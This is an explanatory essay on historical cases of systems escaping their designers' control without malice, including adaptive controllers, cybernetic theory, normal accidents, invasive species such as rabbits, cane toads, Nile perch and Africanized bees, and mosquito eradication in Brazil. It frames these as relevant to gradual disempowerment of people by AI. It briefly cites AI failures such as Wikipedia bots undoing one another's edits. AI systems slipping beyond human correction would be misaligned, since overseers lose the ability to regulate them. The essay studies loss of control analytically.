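# Historical cases of complex systems escaping their designers' control without malice

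## Losing control of a system without anyone meaning harm

As computer control grew more complex in the 1970s and 1980s, engineers encountered a fault that thermostats and other simple controllers had never shown. An adaptive controller, which keeps revising its estimates of how the machine it controls behaves, would run smoothly for a long time, start to oscillate, and then settle down again. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) explain this "bursting" in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. While the machine ran steadily, its signals carried too little information to keep the estimates accurate, so they drifted. Eventually the errors grew large enough to cause oscillation, which gave the controller the information it needed to correct them. No part had broken, and the fault appeared only when the controller ran real equipment, so its designers could not have predicted it.

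Bursting is a small example of a wider pattern. People build or release a system for some purpose, it behaves in ways they did not intend, and they cannot correct it right away, even though nobody meant harm. The cases in this section cover species that people carried to new countries, programs that trade shares, software that sets prices, and recommender systems, which choose and rank what each user of a website or app sees. These cases are also relevant to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

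"Regulation" here means observing a system and acting on it to keep its behaviour within intended limits. A regulator is whoever or whatever does this, such as a firm, a government agency or an automatic rule. The term does not refer to legal rules here.

### What counts as a case

An episode counts if a person or organisation designed or released a system, the system then went beyond the limits they intended, and this did not depend on anyone meaning harm. Some of the people involved may have meant harm, as long as events would have gone much the same way without them.

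This section excludes sabotage. In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in 8 of them, including a theft of cryptocurrency and several cases of users manipulating software into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. One of the eight arguably involved no malice. Programs written to edit Wikipedia ended up countering one another's edits, which could happen without any owner wanting a conflict because each program was doing what its owner wanted.

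Losing control of a system involves a process that keeps going after the first failure, so ordinary accidents that end there don't count either. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) mentions a translation system that turned "Good morning" into "Attack them", which led to the arrest of an innocent man. This was serious for the man, but the error was complete once the translation appeared on the screen.

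Harm that someone knowingly accepts for profit is the hardest category to separate from loss of control. If a factory owner poisons a river because the fines are cheap, the factory is working as intended. But suppose a firm installs pricing software in good faith, notices a year later that its margins have risen for reasons nobody there can explain, and leaves the software running. The first year looks like lost control, but the decision to keep running the software looks more like acceptance. Several of the historical cases are similarly ambiguous, so it helps to ask separately what people knew when they released a system and what they knew when they declined to stop it.

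### Explanations from Merton to Perrow

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave an early systematic account of the problem in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton listed five reasons people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions. They may lack the necessary knowledge. They may make an error, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider later effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may require the action regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction may change the behaviour it describes and so prove false. More research would help with ignorance and error, but it does little for people who would rather not look, which is one reason unforeseen harm is so hard to distinguish from harm that was knowingly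 accepted.

Merton's list concerns the moment of decision. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a general result about a different problem, whether people can pull a system back afterwards. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he described regulation as a game in which a disturbance occurs, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome for each pair. He assumed that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so the regulator cannot keep the outcome the same by repeating one response.

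Take nine possible disturbances and three available responses. Suppose the regulator wants the same outcome every time. Each response can produce that outcome for at most one disturbance, so three responses deal with three disturbances, and the fourth disturbance has to let in a second outcome. Over all nine, the regulator cannot hold the number of different outcomes below 9/3 = 3. To guarantee a single outcome it would need at least nine responses. If variety means the logarithm of the number of possibilities, with $V_D$ for the disturbances, $V_R$ for the regulator's responses and $V_O$ for the outcomes, then

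$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It is a fact about how one can fill in a table, so it doesn't depend on experiments and no invention can get around it.

In the same way, a regulator is limited by the capacity of the channel through which it learns of disturbances. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. Intelligence arrives through ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at two bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of what even a highly skilled general would need for complete regulation.

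Passive buffering can absorb disturbances, so a regulator doesn't always need as many responses as there are disturbances, although people often state the law as if it did. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn account for buffering by adding a term, $-K$, to the right-hand side. Their example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, more random movement or less. Ashby had also allowed for buffering, contrasting the tortoise, which relies on its shell, with the fencer, who has to watch and parry. This matters for the historical cases because a weak regulator can do fine for centuries behind a good buffer and then fail when somebody removes it. An ocean is such a buffer for an island's wildlife, and a single ship can carry a species across.

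Ashby's game gives the regulator time to respond to each disturbance, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about systems that act too quickly for that. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts with checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Wiener was concerned more with machines' speed than with their cleverness. People may be able to understand any machine they build, but that understanding can come after the machine has finished, so their criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

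Operators can lose control of a system even when they have a working off switch. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because the brain no longer receives signals about where the legs are. His other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner can stop the line on any day, but goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

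Wiener also noted that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. In the historical cases, slow systems matter as much as fast ones. A market can fall too fast for anyone to intervene, while a plant can spread so slowly that no official sees much change during their time in office.

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to the subject through the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that interactive complexity and tight coupling together make some accidents inevitable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that each part depends so closely on others that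 a change in one quickly alters the rest. A system can have one property without the other, as Bianchi and colleagues illustrate with Perrow's examples. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if one professor falls ill, another can teach the class. A railway is tightly coupled, but its interactions are mostly linear. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands what is happening.

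Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, though he thought they were rare. According to the summary of his book on Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* page, they differ from ordinary component failures in that the designers had not anticipated the interaction. Dulac and colleagues add that accidents can happen without any part failing, since parts that work exactly to specification can interact unsafely. Added safety devices can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra precaution in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

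Perrow concluded that people should give up some technologies altogether. A group at Berkeley replied with research on what they called high-reliability organisations, which they began in the mid-1980s, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. In 1991, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* examined three of these organisations: US air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric's power grid. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, all three ran hazardous, complex, tightly coupled technology far more reliably than organisation theory allowed. The carriers were the strangest case, because Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts observed that the Navy runs them very well with a young and largely inexperienced crew, even though half the officers leave each year. The researchers explained this reliability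 partly by the way the organisations let people on the spot make decisions, while constant training and shared goals keep those decisions consistent.

Dulac and colleagues raise a good objection. Air traffic control is safe because its designers removed the coupling, dividing the airspace into sectors with limited handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. By La Porte and Consolini's own account, staff in these organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. The reliable organisations therefore seem to support Perrow's diagnosis more than they refute it.

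Perrow's pessimism is less justified. The only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which does add complexity. Designers can also simplify a system or put slack between its parts, though this usually reduces efficiency. Bianchi and colleagues give the example of a language model connected to a car's brakes and steering, where a screen asking the driver to confirm each operation loosens the coupling.

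Williams and Yampolskiy try to reconcile the two camps with an idea from Shrivastava and colleagues, that each describes a different stage in the life of one organisation. On this view, a good safety record breeds complacency, and daily practice drifts away from written procedure. When an emergency suddenly requires the parts to work closely together again, an organisation that was highly reliable can have the accident Perrow predicted. This seems plausible but is hard to test, since anyone who looks for drift after an accident can usually find it.

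The Berkeley findings offer limited reassurance about introduced species and markets, because nobody has nearly full knowledge of an ecosystem and no single organisation trains everyone who trades in a market. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* deals with sudden accidents and sets aside slow, diffuse harm such as the effects of burning fossil fuels, so its theory suits a market crash that lasts minutes much better than a species invasion that lasts decades.

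### Feedback and detection delay

The fast and slow cases share a feedback loop. In reinforcing feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when more rabbits have more young. In balancing feedback, a change sets off a counteracting one, as when a thermostat switches on the heating in a cold room. Ashby called properties of the reinforcing kind "autocatalytic". He noted that a large system made of many similar parts may look settled while such a property is absent, but it is unstable, because a single occurrence of the property can start a growing departure from that state.

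Detection delay is the time between when unwanted behaviour starts and when someone able to act recognises it. If a farmer sees the problem but has no means of dealing with it, the delay continues.

When a loop is reinforcing, a short delay can put a quantity beyond a regulator's capacity to control it. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles each period, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A regulator can remove 10 units per period, and whatever is left doubles again. If the regulator checks every period from the start, it finds 2 units and removes them. If it first checks at period 4, it finds 16 and removes 10, then finds 12 and removes 10, then finds 4 and removes them all. If it first checks at period 5, it finds 32 and removes 10, and the remaining 22 double to 44. The quantity then keeps growing even though the regulator removes 10 units every period.

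The break-even point is twice the removal capacity, here 20 units, and the quantity passed it between periods 4 and 5. A delay of one period therefore turns an easy success into a permanent failure, and nothing visible happens when the quantity crosses that point. If the quantity had grown by one unit a period instead of doubling, there would have been only 6 units at the same inspection, and they could all have been removed at once.

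A stronger regulator can make up for lateness, within limits. The table gives the quantity found each period when removal starts at period 5.

| Removal capacity per period | Period 5 | Period 6 | Period 7 | Period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 44 | 68 | 116 |
| 16 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 20 | 32 | 24 | 8 | 0 |

Each further period of delay doubles the capacity needed for any given row. Frequent inspection does not help much if it is too coarse to detect small quantities. An inspector who overlooks 2 units will find 64 five periods later. The doubling eventually stops when a balancing loop takes over, as when food runs out or buyers come back to a falling market, but often at a level far outside what anyone intended.

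### Grading the outcomes

The three rows roughly match three grades of outcome. An episode is *recovered* if people regained control and largely restored the earlier state. It is *contained* if continuing effort limits the harm but does not restore the earlier state. In the middle row, for example, the regulator removes 16 units every period and would be overrun if it stopped. An episode is *unrecovered* if people regained neither control nor the earlier state.

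The arithmetic makes recovery look easier than it may be in one respect, because it counts recovery as complete once the quantity is back to zero. There may be hysteresis, where undoing the cause of a change is not enough to undo the change, or lock-in, where people, firms or institutions have come to depend on the new state.

Four questions apply to every case:

- What loop drove it, and did any balancing loop work against it?
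- Who could act, and with how many different responses?
- How late did they know, measured against the speed of the loop?
- What did they restore: control, the earlier state, both or neither?

Any judgment that an episode is contained or recovered needs a date, because containment lasts only as long as somebody funds it, and a recovered episode can start again from a few survivors.

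## Introduced species that spread out of control

An invasion can begin with a few animals, so a few survivors can restart it. Four releases between 1859 and 1957 began with two dozen rabbits, about a hundred toads, an unknown number of fish and 26 queen bees, respectively. Each release had a practical purpose, but each species spread over far more territory than the people responsible had planned.

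### Rabbits in Victoria, 1859

The First Fleet, which founded the British colony at Sydney in 1788, carried five domestic rabbits. Over the next 70 years colonists imported rabbits to mainland Australia more than 90 times and reported releasing at least 30 per cent of these consignments into the wild. Most of the resulting populations died out or did not spread. Reports from the period mention tame animals with floppy ears and fancy coats, which suggests domestic stock (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022, *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*).

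Thomas Austin, an English settler, wanted rabbits to hunt on his estate at Barwon Park, near Geelong in Victoria. His family in Somerset had trouble finding wild ones. A relative later recalled that they took six half-grown rabbits from nests and added seven that villagers had kept in hutches to make up the number. The thirteen rabbits left England in October 1859, but 24 landed in Melbourne on Christmas Day, so they had probably bred on the way. Within three years there were thousands. Austin saw this growth as a success, and in 1865 he boasted to a newspaper that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his estate.

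The rabbits advanced at about 100 km a year and reached Australia's west coast by 1906. In 50 years they covered an area 13 times their native range in Spain and Portugal. This is the fastest colonisation on record for an introduced mammal.

Old books contained warnings about rabbits. The Greek geographer Strabo described a plague of rabbits in the Balearic Islands so bad that the inhabitants asked the Roman emperor for help. In the fifteenth century, settlers on Porto Santo, near Madeira, abandoned their settlement to rabbits descended from one pregnant doe. But seventy years of experience in Australia, which was more recent and closer to home, suggested that rabbits would not spread out of control. Relying on that experience was an example of what Merton called error, which includes assuming that what worked in the past will keep working.

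Historians long blamed Austin for the whole invasion, but an earlier genetic study had argued for several introductions. Alves and colleagues compared the protein-coding DNA of 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia. Fifty-seven of the mainland Australian rabbits belonged to one genetic group that stretched across thousands of kilometres. The other five came from Sydney and nearby Cattai and had separate origins. Genetic diversity in the main group fell with distance from Barwon Park, as expected if small groups kept founding new populations. The main group's rare variants matched those of rabbits from south-west England, and its maternal lines went back to about five females.

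Alves and colleagues think this release succeeded after so many had failed because Austin's rabbits had wild ancestry. Another possible explanation is that the land had changed, since sheep and cattle farmers had opened up pasture and killed predators. Alves and colleagues reply that better land should have caused several local populations to spread at once, whereas the genetic data show a single origin. This is a good argument against land as the only cause, but weaker support for wild ancestry, since one successful release could also owe something to luck. The better evidence for wild ancestry comes from Tasmania and New Zealand, where rabbits had also lived harmlessly for decades before their numbers exploded in the 1860s, around the time that rabbits of wild descent arrived.

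After decades of control campaigns, including the use of the viral disease myxomatosis, rabbits still affect 322 threatened species in Australia and cost its farmers more than A$200 million a year, according to *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release with pindone*.

### Cane toads in Queensland, 1935

Austin acted alone, but nearly every institution that could have stopped the cane toad's introduction supported it. Beetle larvae were eating the roots of Queensland's sugar cane, and scientists at the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations had had little success with chemicals. In 1932 one of them, Arthur Bell, heard at a conference in Puerto Rico that a large American toad controlled such beetles. His colleague Reginald Mungomery went to Hawaii in June 1935 and collected 102 toads, 51 of each sex, according to Queensland Historical Atlas' *Introducing cane toad*.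 All but one survived the voyage. They bred in an enclosure near Gordonvale, and the Bureau released 2,400 toads on 19 August, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*. The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* adds that nobody had studied the likely effect on other wildlife or checked that the toads would eat the Queensland beetles.

As the toads arrived, press reports raised doubts about whether they could catch Queensland's beetles. In Puerto Rico the adult beetles returned to the soil every morning, where a toad could catch them, but the Queensland species stayed in the trees for about two weeks. *TOAD ARMY LANDS* (Miller, 2012) quotes a Rockhampton newspaper that explained this difference in 1935 but still found no reason to think the toad would become a pest.

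Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, wrote that the cane toad had no enemies, ate anything and bred all year, and that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". He persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases in November 1935. Queensland's cane growers protested, the state's premier and agriculture minister supported them, and Prime Minister Joseph Lyons lifted the ban in 1936. Thousands of young toads were already loose when the ban began, so keeping it would probably have slowed the spread without preventing it.

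Froggatt was the only opponent to speak publicly, and other scientists accused him of "an incurable bias". The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* lists the support for introducing the toad: a published paper, international peer review, the approval of Australia's main scientific body, and the recent success of an imported moth, which in 1926 had brought the prickly pear, the cactus in Froggatt's warning, under control. By the standards of the time, the toad's supporters were competent people following good practice.

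The toads had no appreciable effect on the cane beetles, and officials took decades to recognize the problems the toads caused. In 1947 officials doubted that toads could have reached Brisbane, because they thought southern Queensland was too dry for them. That same year, graziers complained of toads 40 miles outside the sugar districts, and the Agriculture Department replied that its enquiries before the import had found no danger to livestock. Bell even counted it as a virtue that toads poisoned the snakes that ate them. The government first declared the toad a problem species in 1950, and the first survey of its effects on native animals appeared in 1975, 40 years after the release.

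*A Toad More Traveled* (Urban, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) estimates that cane toads occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia. Rick Shine, a biologist who has studied the toads for years, considers their impact profound but sometimes difficult to separate from natural fluctuations in ecosystems that few people had studied.

### Nile perch in Lake Victoria, 1954

Catches of tilapia and other native food fish were falling in Lake Victoria by the early 1950s. In 1954 somebody put Nile perch, a large predator, into the lake at Jinja in Uganda. The number is unknown because the release was illegal. *Was Lates Late?* (Downing, Galic and colleagues, 2013) lists what followed. Fishermen caught eight young perch in 1960, too small to be the original fish. The Ugandan authorities then officially released 35 young adults and 339 fingerlings in 1962 and 1963, and Kenya added eight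 more.

For years after Nile perch were introduced to Lake Victoria, almost nothing seemed to happen. Then the perch population boomed, starting in Kenya in 1979, in Uganda in 1982 and in Tanzania in 1983. By the mid-1980s, perch had replaced most native species in fishing catches.

The haplochromine cichlids suffered most. These small fish had evolved in only 15,000 years into some 700 species found nowhere else. Before the boom, an hour of trawling in the Mwanza Gulf, at the Tanzanian end, brought up an average of 1,140 kg of them, according to *Two new species of zooplanktivorous haplochromine cichlids from Lake Victoria, Tanzania*. In the 1980s they almost vanished from the gulf. By the 1990s biologists thought more than 200 species were extinct, according to *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria*, though some populations have since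 recovered.

Nile perch prefer haplochromine cichlids to other prey. A predator that exhausts its prey normally starves until its numbers fall, which is a balancing loop, but Nile perch eat their own young when cichlids run short, so adults can survive for a while after the cichlids are gone. Some ecologists also suspect a reinforcing loop. If cichlids eat young perch or compete with them, every cichlid an adult perch eats improves the next generation's chances of survival.

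The perch may not be the only cause of the cichlids' decline. *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria* examines fish teeth in cores of lake sediment, which go back much further than catch records. It concludes that cichlids had begun to decline before anyone caught perch there in the 1970s, and that heavier fishing and nutrient enrichment came earlier still. On this account, the perch sped up a collapse already under way. That seems compatible with the trawl figures, since a slow decline and a sudden near-disappearance can both have happened.

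Meanwhile, the perch became valuable. Native fish had supplied local and regional markets through small businesses, but perch went to filleting factories and then abroad. The factories had to run near capacity to cover their costs, so they needed large catches every year. Downing and colleagues describe the perch as an export that supports millions of livelihoods, and by the time they wrote, people around the lake were worried about overfishing it. Their paper sets out four hypotheses about how perch and native cichlids affect each other, with the measures that would sustain perch stocks under each. Under one hypothesis, the theoretical options are to cull the cichlids and to introduce more perch. This is a form of lock-in, because the fishery that perch were released to rescue now had a reason to protect them.

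### African honeybees in Brazil, 1957

The Brazilian government asked the geneticist Warwick Kerr to breed a bee that would make more honey in the tropics. *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon* gives the usual account. In 1956 Kerr brought 36 queens from southern Africa to a research station in São Paulo state and crossed them with European drones. The remaining 29 colonies lived in hives fitted with queen excluders, grids that let workers through but hold back the larger queen. In October 1957 a local beekeeper noticed the excluders and removed them, and 26 queens left with small swarms.

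Kerr's team had evidently considered escape, since they fitted a device to prevent it. The device was sound, but it depended on everyone who came near the hives knowing why it was there.

European bees had lived in Brazil since about 1839 without spreading far from where people kept them. The African bees mated with them, and their hybrid descendants, known as Africanized bees, reached southern Mexico in 1986, more than 6,000 km from São Paulo in a straight line. They had spread at an average of over 200 km a year. *Africanized bees extend their distribution in California* (Lin, McBroome and colleagues, 2018) reported them as far north as Napa and Sacramento.

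Existing honey bees did little to stop the spread of Africanized bees, and mostly interbred with them. In Mexico's Yucatán peninsula, a feral population that had been mainly European before 1986 carried few African maternal genes in 1989. By 1998 most of its genes were African, according to *Africanization of a feral honey bee (Apis mellifera) population in South Texas*. The paper also notes that the bees never reached some areas where biologists had expected them.

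The breeding project produced roughly the bee Kerr had been asked for. Africanized bees survive better and make more honey in the tropics than European ones. They can also live with the parasitic mite *Varroa* without treatment, a benefit nobody could have planned because the mite only reached Brazil later. However, they defend their nests so fiercely that beekeepers had to move their hives to remote places, as *Managed European-Derived Honey Bee, Apis mellifera sspp, Colonies Reduce African-Matriline Honey Bee* describes. They also spread across two continents, and Kerr had no way to recall them.

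### From a few founders to a moving front

In all four invasions, a few animals survived, their numbers stayed too low to notice, the growth became obvious, and the population then spread to new areas.

An introduced population is most vulnerable when it is new and tiny, since a bad season or an unlucky death can wipe it out. Yet surprisingly few animals can be enough to survive this stage. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* cites a field population of beetles that descended from one pregnant female and lasted at least five years.

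Biologists spent years looking for what triggered the perch boom a quarter of a century after the release. Downing and colleagues tested the possibility that nothing had triggered it. They assumed a starting population of four fish weighing about 400 grams in total, a growth rate of 0.73 a year and an upper limit of 963,200 tonnes for the whole lake. With those figures, the population doubles roughly every 11 months until it nears the limit. The table gives the values from their equation for selected years.

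| Years after release | Perch in the lake (tonnes) | Share of the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | under 0.0001% |
| 15 | 22 | 0.002% |
| 20 | 850 | 0.09% |
| 25 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 30 | 547,000 | 57% |

In the model, the perch population grows at a constant rate and would have reached about 300 grams per square kilometre of lake after 15 years. The model puts the start of the boom in 1979, which is when it began in Kenya. It also implies that the official releases of the 1960s were almost irrelevant, because the illegally introduced fish would already have outweighed the released fish twentyfold.

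In Lake Kyoga, which also received perch in the 1950s, the boom came at least five years earlier than the same model predicts. But Lake Victoria's lag needs no special cause, so a quiet period is poor evidence of safety. The rabbits' 70 quiet years had a different explanation. They spread only after a release that established a growing population, and none had been doubling unseen since 1788.

Once a population has filled its first patch of ground, further growth has to come from the edge. Animals in the middle have no room to increase, while those that wander outward find empty country and multiply there. The British statistician Ronald Fisher worked out the resulting speed in 1937 for a gene spreading through a population, and J. G. Skellam applied the idea to the spread of animals and plants in 1951. Along a line, the equation is

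$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial t} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right) + D\,\frac{\partial^2 N}{\partial x^2}$$

where $N$ is the density of animals at place $x$ and time $t$, and $K$ is the density at which growth stops. The growth rate $r$ is births minus deaths per head per year while the species is still rare. The diffusion coefficient $D$ measures how widely animals scatter. For random movement over open ground, $D$ is a quarter of the mean squared distance between an animal's positions a year apart.

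Far ahead of the front there are so few animals that $N/K$ is close to zero. If density there tails off as $e^{-a(x-vt)}$, with $v$ the speed of the front and $a$ the steepness of the tail, the equation reduces to $v = r/a + Da$. This is smallest when $a=\sqrt{r/D}$, and a population that starts from a limited patch settles at that slowest speed:

$$v = 2\sqrt{rD}$$

If a hypothetical animal has $r = 1$ per year, a sparse population grows about 2.7-fold annually. If the typical (root-mean-square) distance an animal moves in a year is 10 km, then $D = 100/4 = 25$ square kilometres per year and $v = 2\sqrt{25} = 10$ km a year. After 20 years the front is 200 km from the starting point and the species occupies about 126,000 square kilometres.

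Because the speed of an invasion is proportional to the square root of $r$, killing enough animals to halve $r$ lowers the speed only from 10 to about 7 km a year. A constant speed does make the spread predictable, however. Urban and colleagues note that the steady advance predicted by the formula matches the spread of the muskrat in Europe, the sea otter in California and the coypu, a large South American rodent, in Britain.

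### Why the toads outran the formula

The cane toad did not spread at the constant speed the formula predicts. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016) report in *Constructing an Invasion Machine* that the front advanced at around 15 km a year early in the invasion and around 60 km a year after eight decades. Other estimates of the early speed go as low as 10 km a year. A forecaster who measured 15 km a year early on and applied the formula would have expected the front to travel 1,200 km in 80 years. If the speed instead rose steadily from 15 to 60 km a year, the front would have covered 3,000 km.

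The formula treats $D$ as fixed, but it evolved in the toads. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, reported that longer-legged toads travelled further and reached new ground first, and that toads in recently invaded areas had relatively longer legs than those in old populations. Some of these links were weak. According to *Welcome, toad overlords* (2006), a blog post about the results, the link between leg length and distance moved accounted for 34 per cent of the variation, the link with order of arrival for 11 per cent, and the link with population age for only 5 per cent. Commenters objected that the fits depended on a few unusual animals. A later study, *It is lonely at the front*, found that relative leg length had first fallen as the toads crossed Australia and then risen again near the front.

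Legs alone are therefore a shaky explanation, but the evidence on movement itself is much better. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, report that daily dispersal rose three- to tenfold among toads at the front. These toads move more often, go further each time and keep to straighter paths, and their offspring inherit the tendency. In the formula, $D$ depends on the square of the typical distance an animal moves, so speed is proportional to that distance. With $r$ unchanged, a fourfold rise in speed needs a fourfold rise in distance, which is within the measured range.

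Shine and colleagues call this process spatial sorting and compare it to a race between rowing boats with randomly chosen crews. The boats in the lead will tend to have better rowers. If the race stops now and then so that neighbouring boats can swap crew, some of the leading boats will end up with better crews than any boat had at the start. Likewise, toads at the front breed with other fast toads because the slow ones are behind them.

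Genes for faster dispersal can become common at the front even if speed doesn't benefit the toads. In a computer model, Shine and colleagues gave dispersal genes no effect on how many offspring an animal left. Those genes showed no consistent trend over 500 generations in a settled population, but they had become common at the front after 100 generations of expansion. Speed may even harm real toads, as fast dispersers suffer spinal injuries and die more often. Ordinary natural selection probably contributes too. *The evolution of growth rates on an expanding range edge* proposes that the uncrowded front favours toads that breed quickly, which would raise $r$ along with $D$.

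Mathematicians have since built evolution into Fisher's equation by letting $D$ vary between individuals and mutate. *Non-local competition slows down front acceleration during dispersal evolution* (2018) gives a short argument for why the front accelerates. $D$ at the front grows in proportion to time $t$. Speed is proportional to $\sqrt{D}$, so it grows as $\sqrt{t}$, and the distance covered grows as $t^{3/2}$. Doubling the time therefore multiplies the distance by about 2.8, compared with 2 at constant speed. The model sets no limit on how mobile an animal can become. Toads must have a limit, so the model can describe only a phase of acceleration.

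Factors other than evolution could also help explain the acceleration. A few long jumps, such as rides in the back of a truck, can start satellite colonies that later merge, speeding up the front without any genetic change. From 1,911 dated sightings, Urban and colleagues found that toads spread faster in hot, low-lying areas with many roads and well-connected habitat, and that the invasion sped up in some regions while it slowed in others. They did not settle how much of the regional acceleration came from the land and how much from evolution. The inherited differences in movement suggest that evolution probably contributed, but the evidence doesn't justify crediting it with the whole fourfold increase.

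For a regulator, the timing of the change in the toads' speed matters more than its cause. Early measurements of their speed were accurate, but the speed was about to change, partly because of the invasion itself.

### How many introductions go wrong

All four species are famous because they spread, so they don't show how likely an introduced species is to spread. Most introduced species never become invasive. The usual estimate is the "tens rule" that Williamson and Brown drew from British records: about one in ten imported species establishes itself in the wild, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, or about one in a hundred overall.

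*Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* reports that Jeschke and Pyšek tested the rule, found that it lacked empirical support, and proposed a figure of 25 per cent for plants and invertebrates. The figure can be higher for birds. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* found that, in Taiwan, species that had already invaded at least two countries had a 59 per cent chance of establishing themselves, compared with 23 per cent for the rest.

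Failed introductions mostly leave no trace, a problem that *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* raises, so the real failure rate is probably higher than the recorded one. The records can also understate how many species become invasive, because some that seem harmless have not yet had time to spread. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* reports that 2,739 of Australia's 26,242 alien plant species, or about 10 per cent, count as invasive. Botanists expect another 5,907 to become weeds, which would bring the share to about a third.

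Deliberate releases are a special case because the people making them want the species to survive and often release it in large numbers. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* reports that 61 per cent of organisms released to control weeds establish themselves. Their safety record is nevertheless good, as about 8 per cent have affected any plant other than the target and under 1 per cent have seriously harmed another plant's population. However, these organisms are usually insects that eat a narrow range of plants, unlike the toad, which Froggatt complained ate everything.

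Repeated releases can make an invasion likely even when each one carries little risk. Hawaii gains 17 to 20 newly established species a year. If one in ten becomes invasive, that is about two new invaders a year, and if one in four does, it is four or five. Australia's rabbits fit the tens rule, with one continental invasion from some 90 importations. A colonist in 1858 could have judged the risk of the next shipment about right and still badly underestimated the risk of continued imports. If each of 90 importations independently has a 1 per cent chance of starting an invasion, the chance that at least one will do so is about 60 per cent.

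## Attempts to eradicate or contain introduced species

Eradication means removing every wild member of a species from a defined area in a campaign that ends. *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* (Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from control, which keeps damage tolerable, and containment, which limits spread. Control and containment must continue as long as the species is present, so only eradication can return the area to its earlier state.

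### An African mosquito in Brazil, 1930–1940

In March 1930 the entomologist Raymond Shannon found larvae of an African malaria mosquito at Natal, on Brazil's north-east coast. The mosquito had probably crossed from Dakar on a mail plane or a fast mail ship. Knols (2025), in *Tackling the unfolding Anopheles stephensi crisis in Africa*, puts the discovery only three weeks after the mosquito's arrival. It was breeding in an area of less than a square kilometre, and opening a dike would have flooded that area with salt water.

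Fred Soper had just arrived to run a yellow fever service for the Brazilian government and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity. He suggested eradicating the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* to everyone who could order it. As Soper recalled in *Paris Green in the Eradication of Anopheles gambiae* (1966), the state governor would not flood the land, the federal government would not press a governor in an election year, and the Foundation thought Soper had enough to do. Detecting the mosquito had taken only weeks, but a full campaign against it did not begin until 1939.

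In 1931 Soper's staff began treating Natal's pools with Paris green, an arsenic compound that kills larvae, and by the following year the mosquito was gone from the town. But malaria had broken out 180 km away in June 1931, which convinced Soper that eradication was no longer possible. He therefore failed to see what the treatment had achieved in Natal, and nobody tried to repeat it inland. Drought then slowed the mosquito for five years. Soper later came to think he had made a mistake, and claimed that 15 or 20 men could have kept the mosquito out of the narrow valleys leading to the interior, according to *A historical perspective on malaria control in Brazil* (Griffing, Tauil and colleagues, 2015).

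In 1937 the mosquito reached better-watered country, and the following year it caused a malaria epidemic. Griffing and colleagues report 150,000 cases and 14,000 deaths in eight months, and some of the other counts they cite are higher. The government set up a special malaria service under Soper in January 1939. By then the mosquito occupied about 31,000 square kilometres according to Griffing and colleagues, or 54,000 according to Knols. Brazil spent $500,000 that year and the Foundation $100,000, followed by another $230,000 in 1940. The service eventually employed some 4,000 guards.

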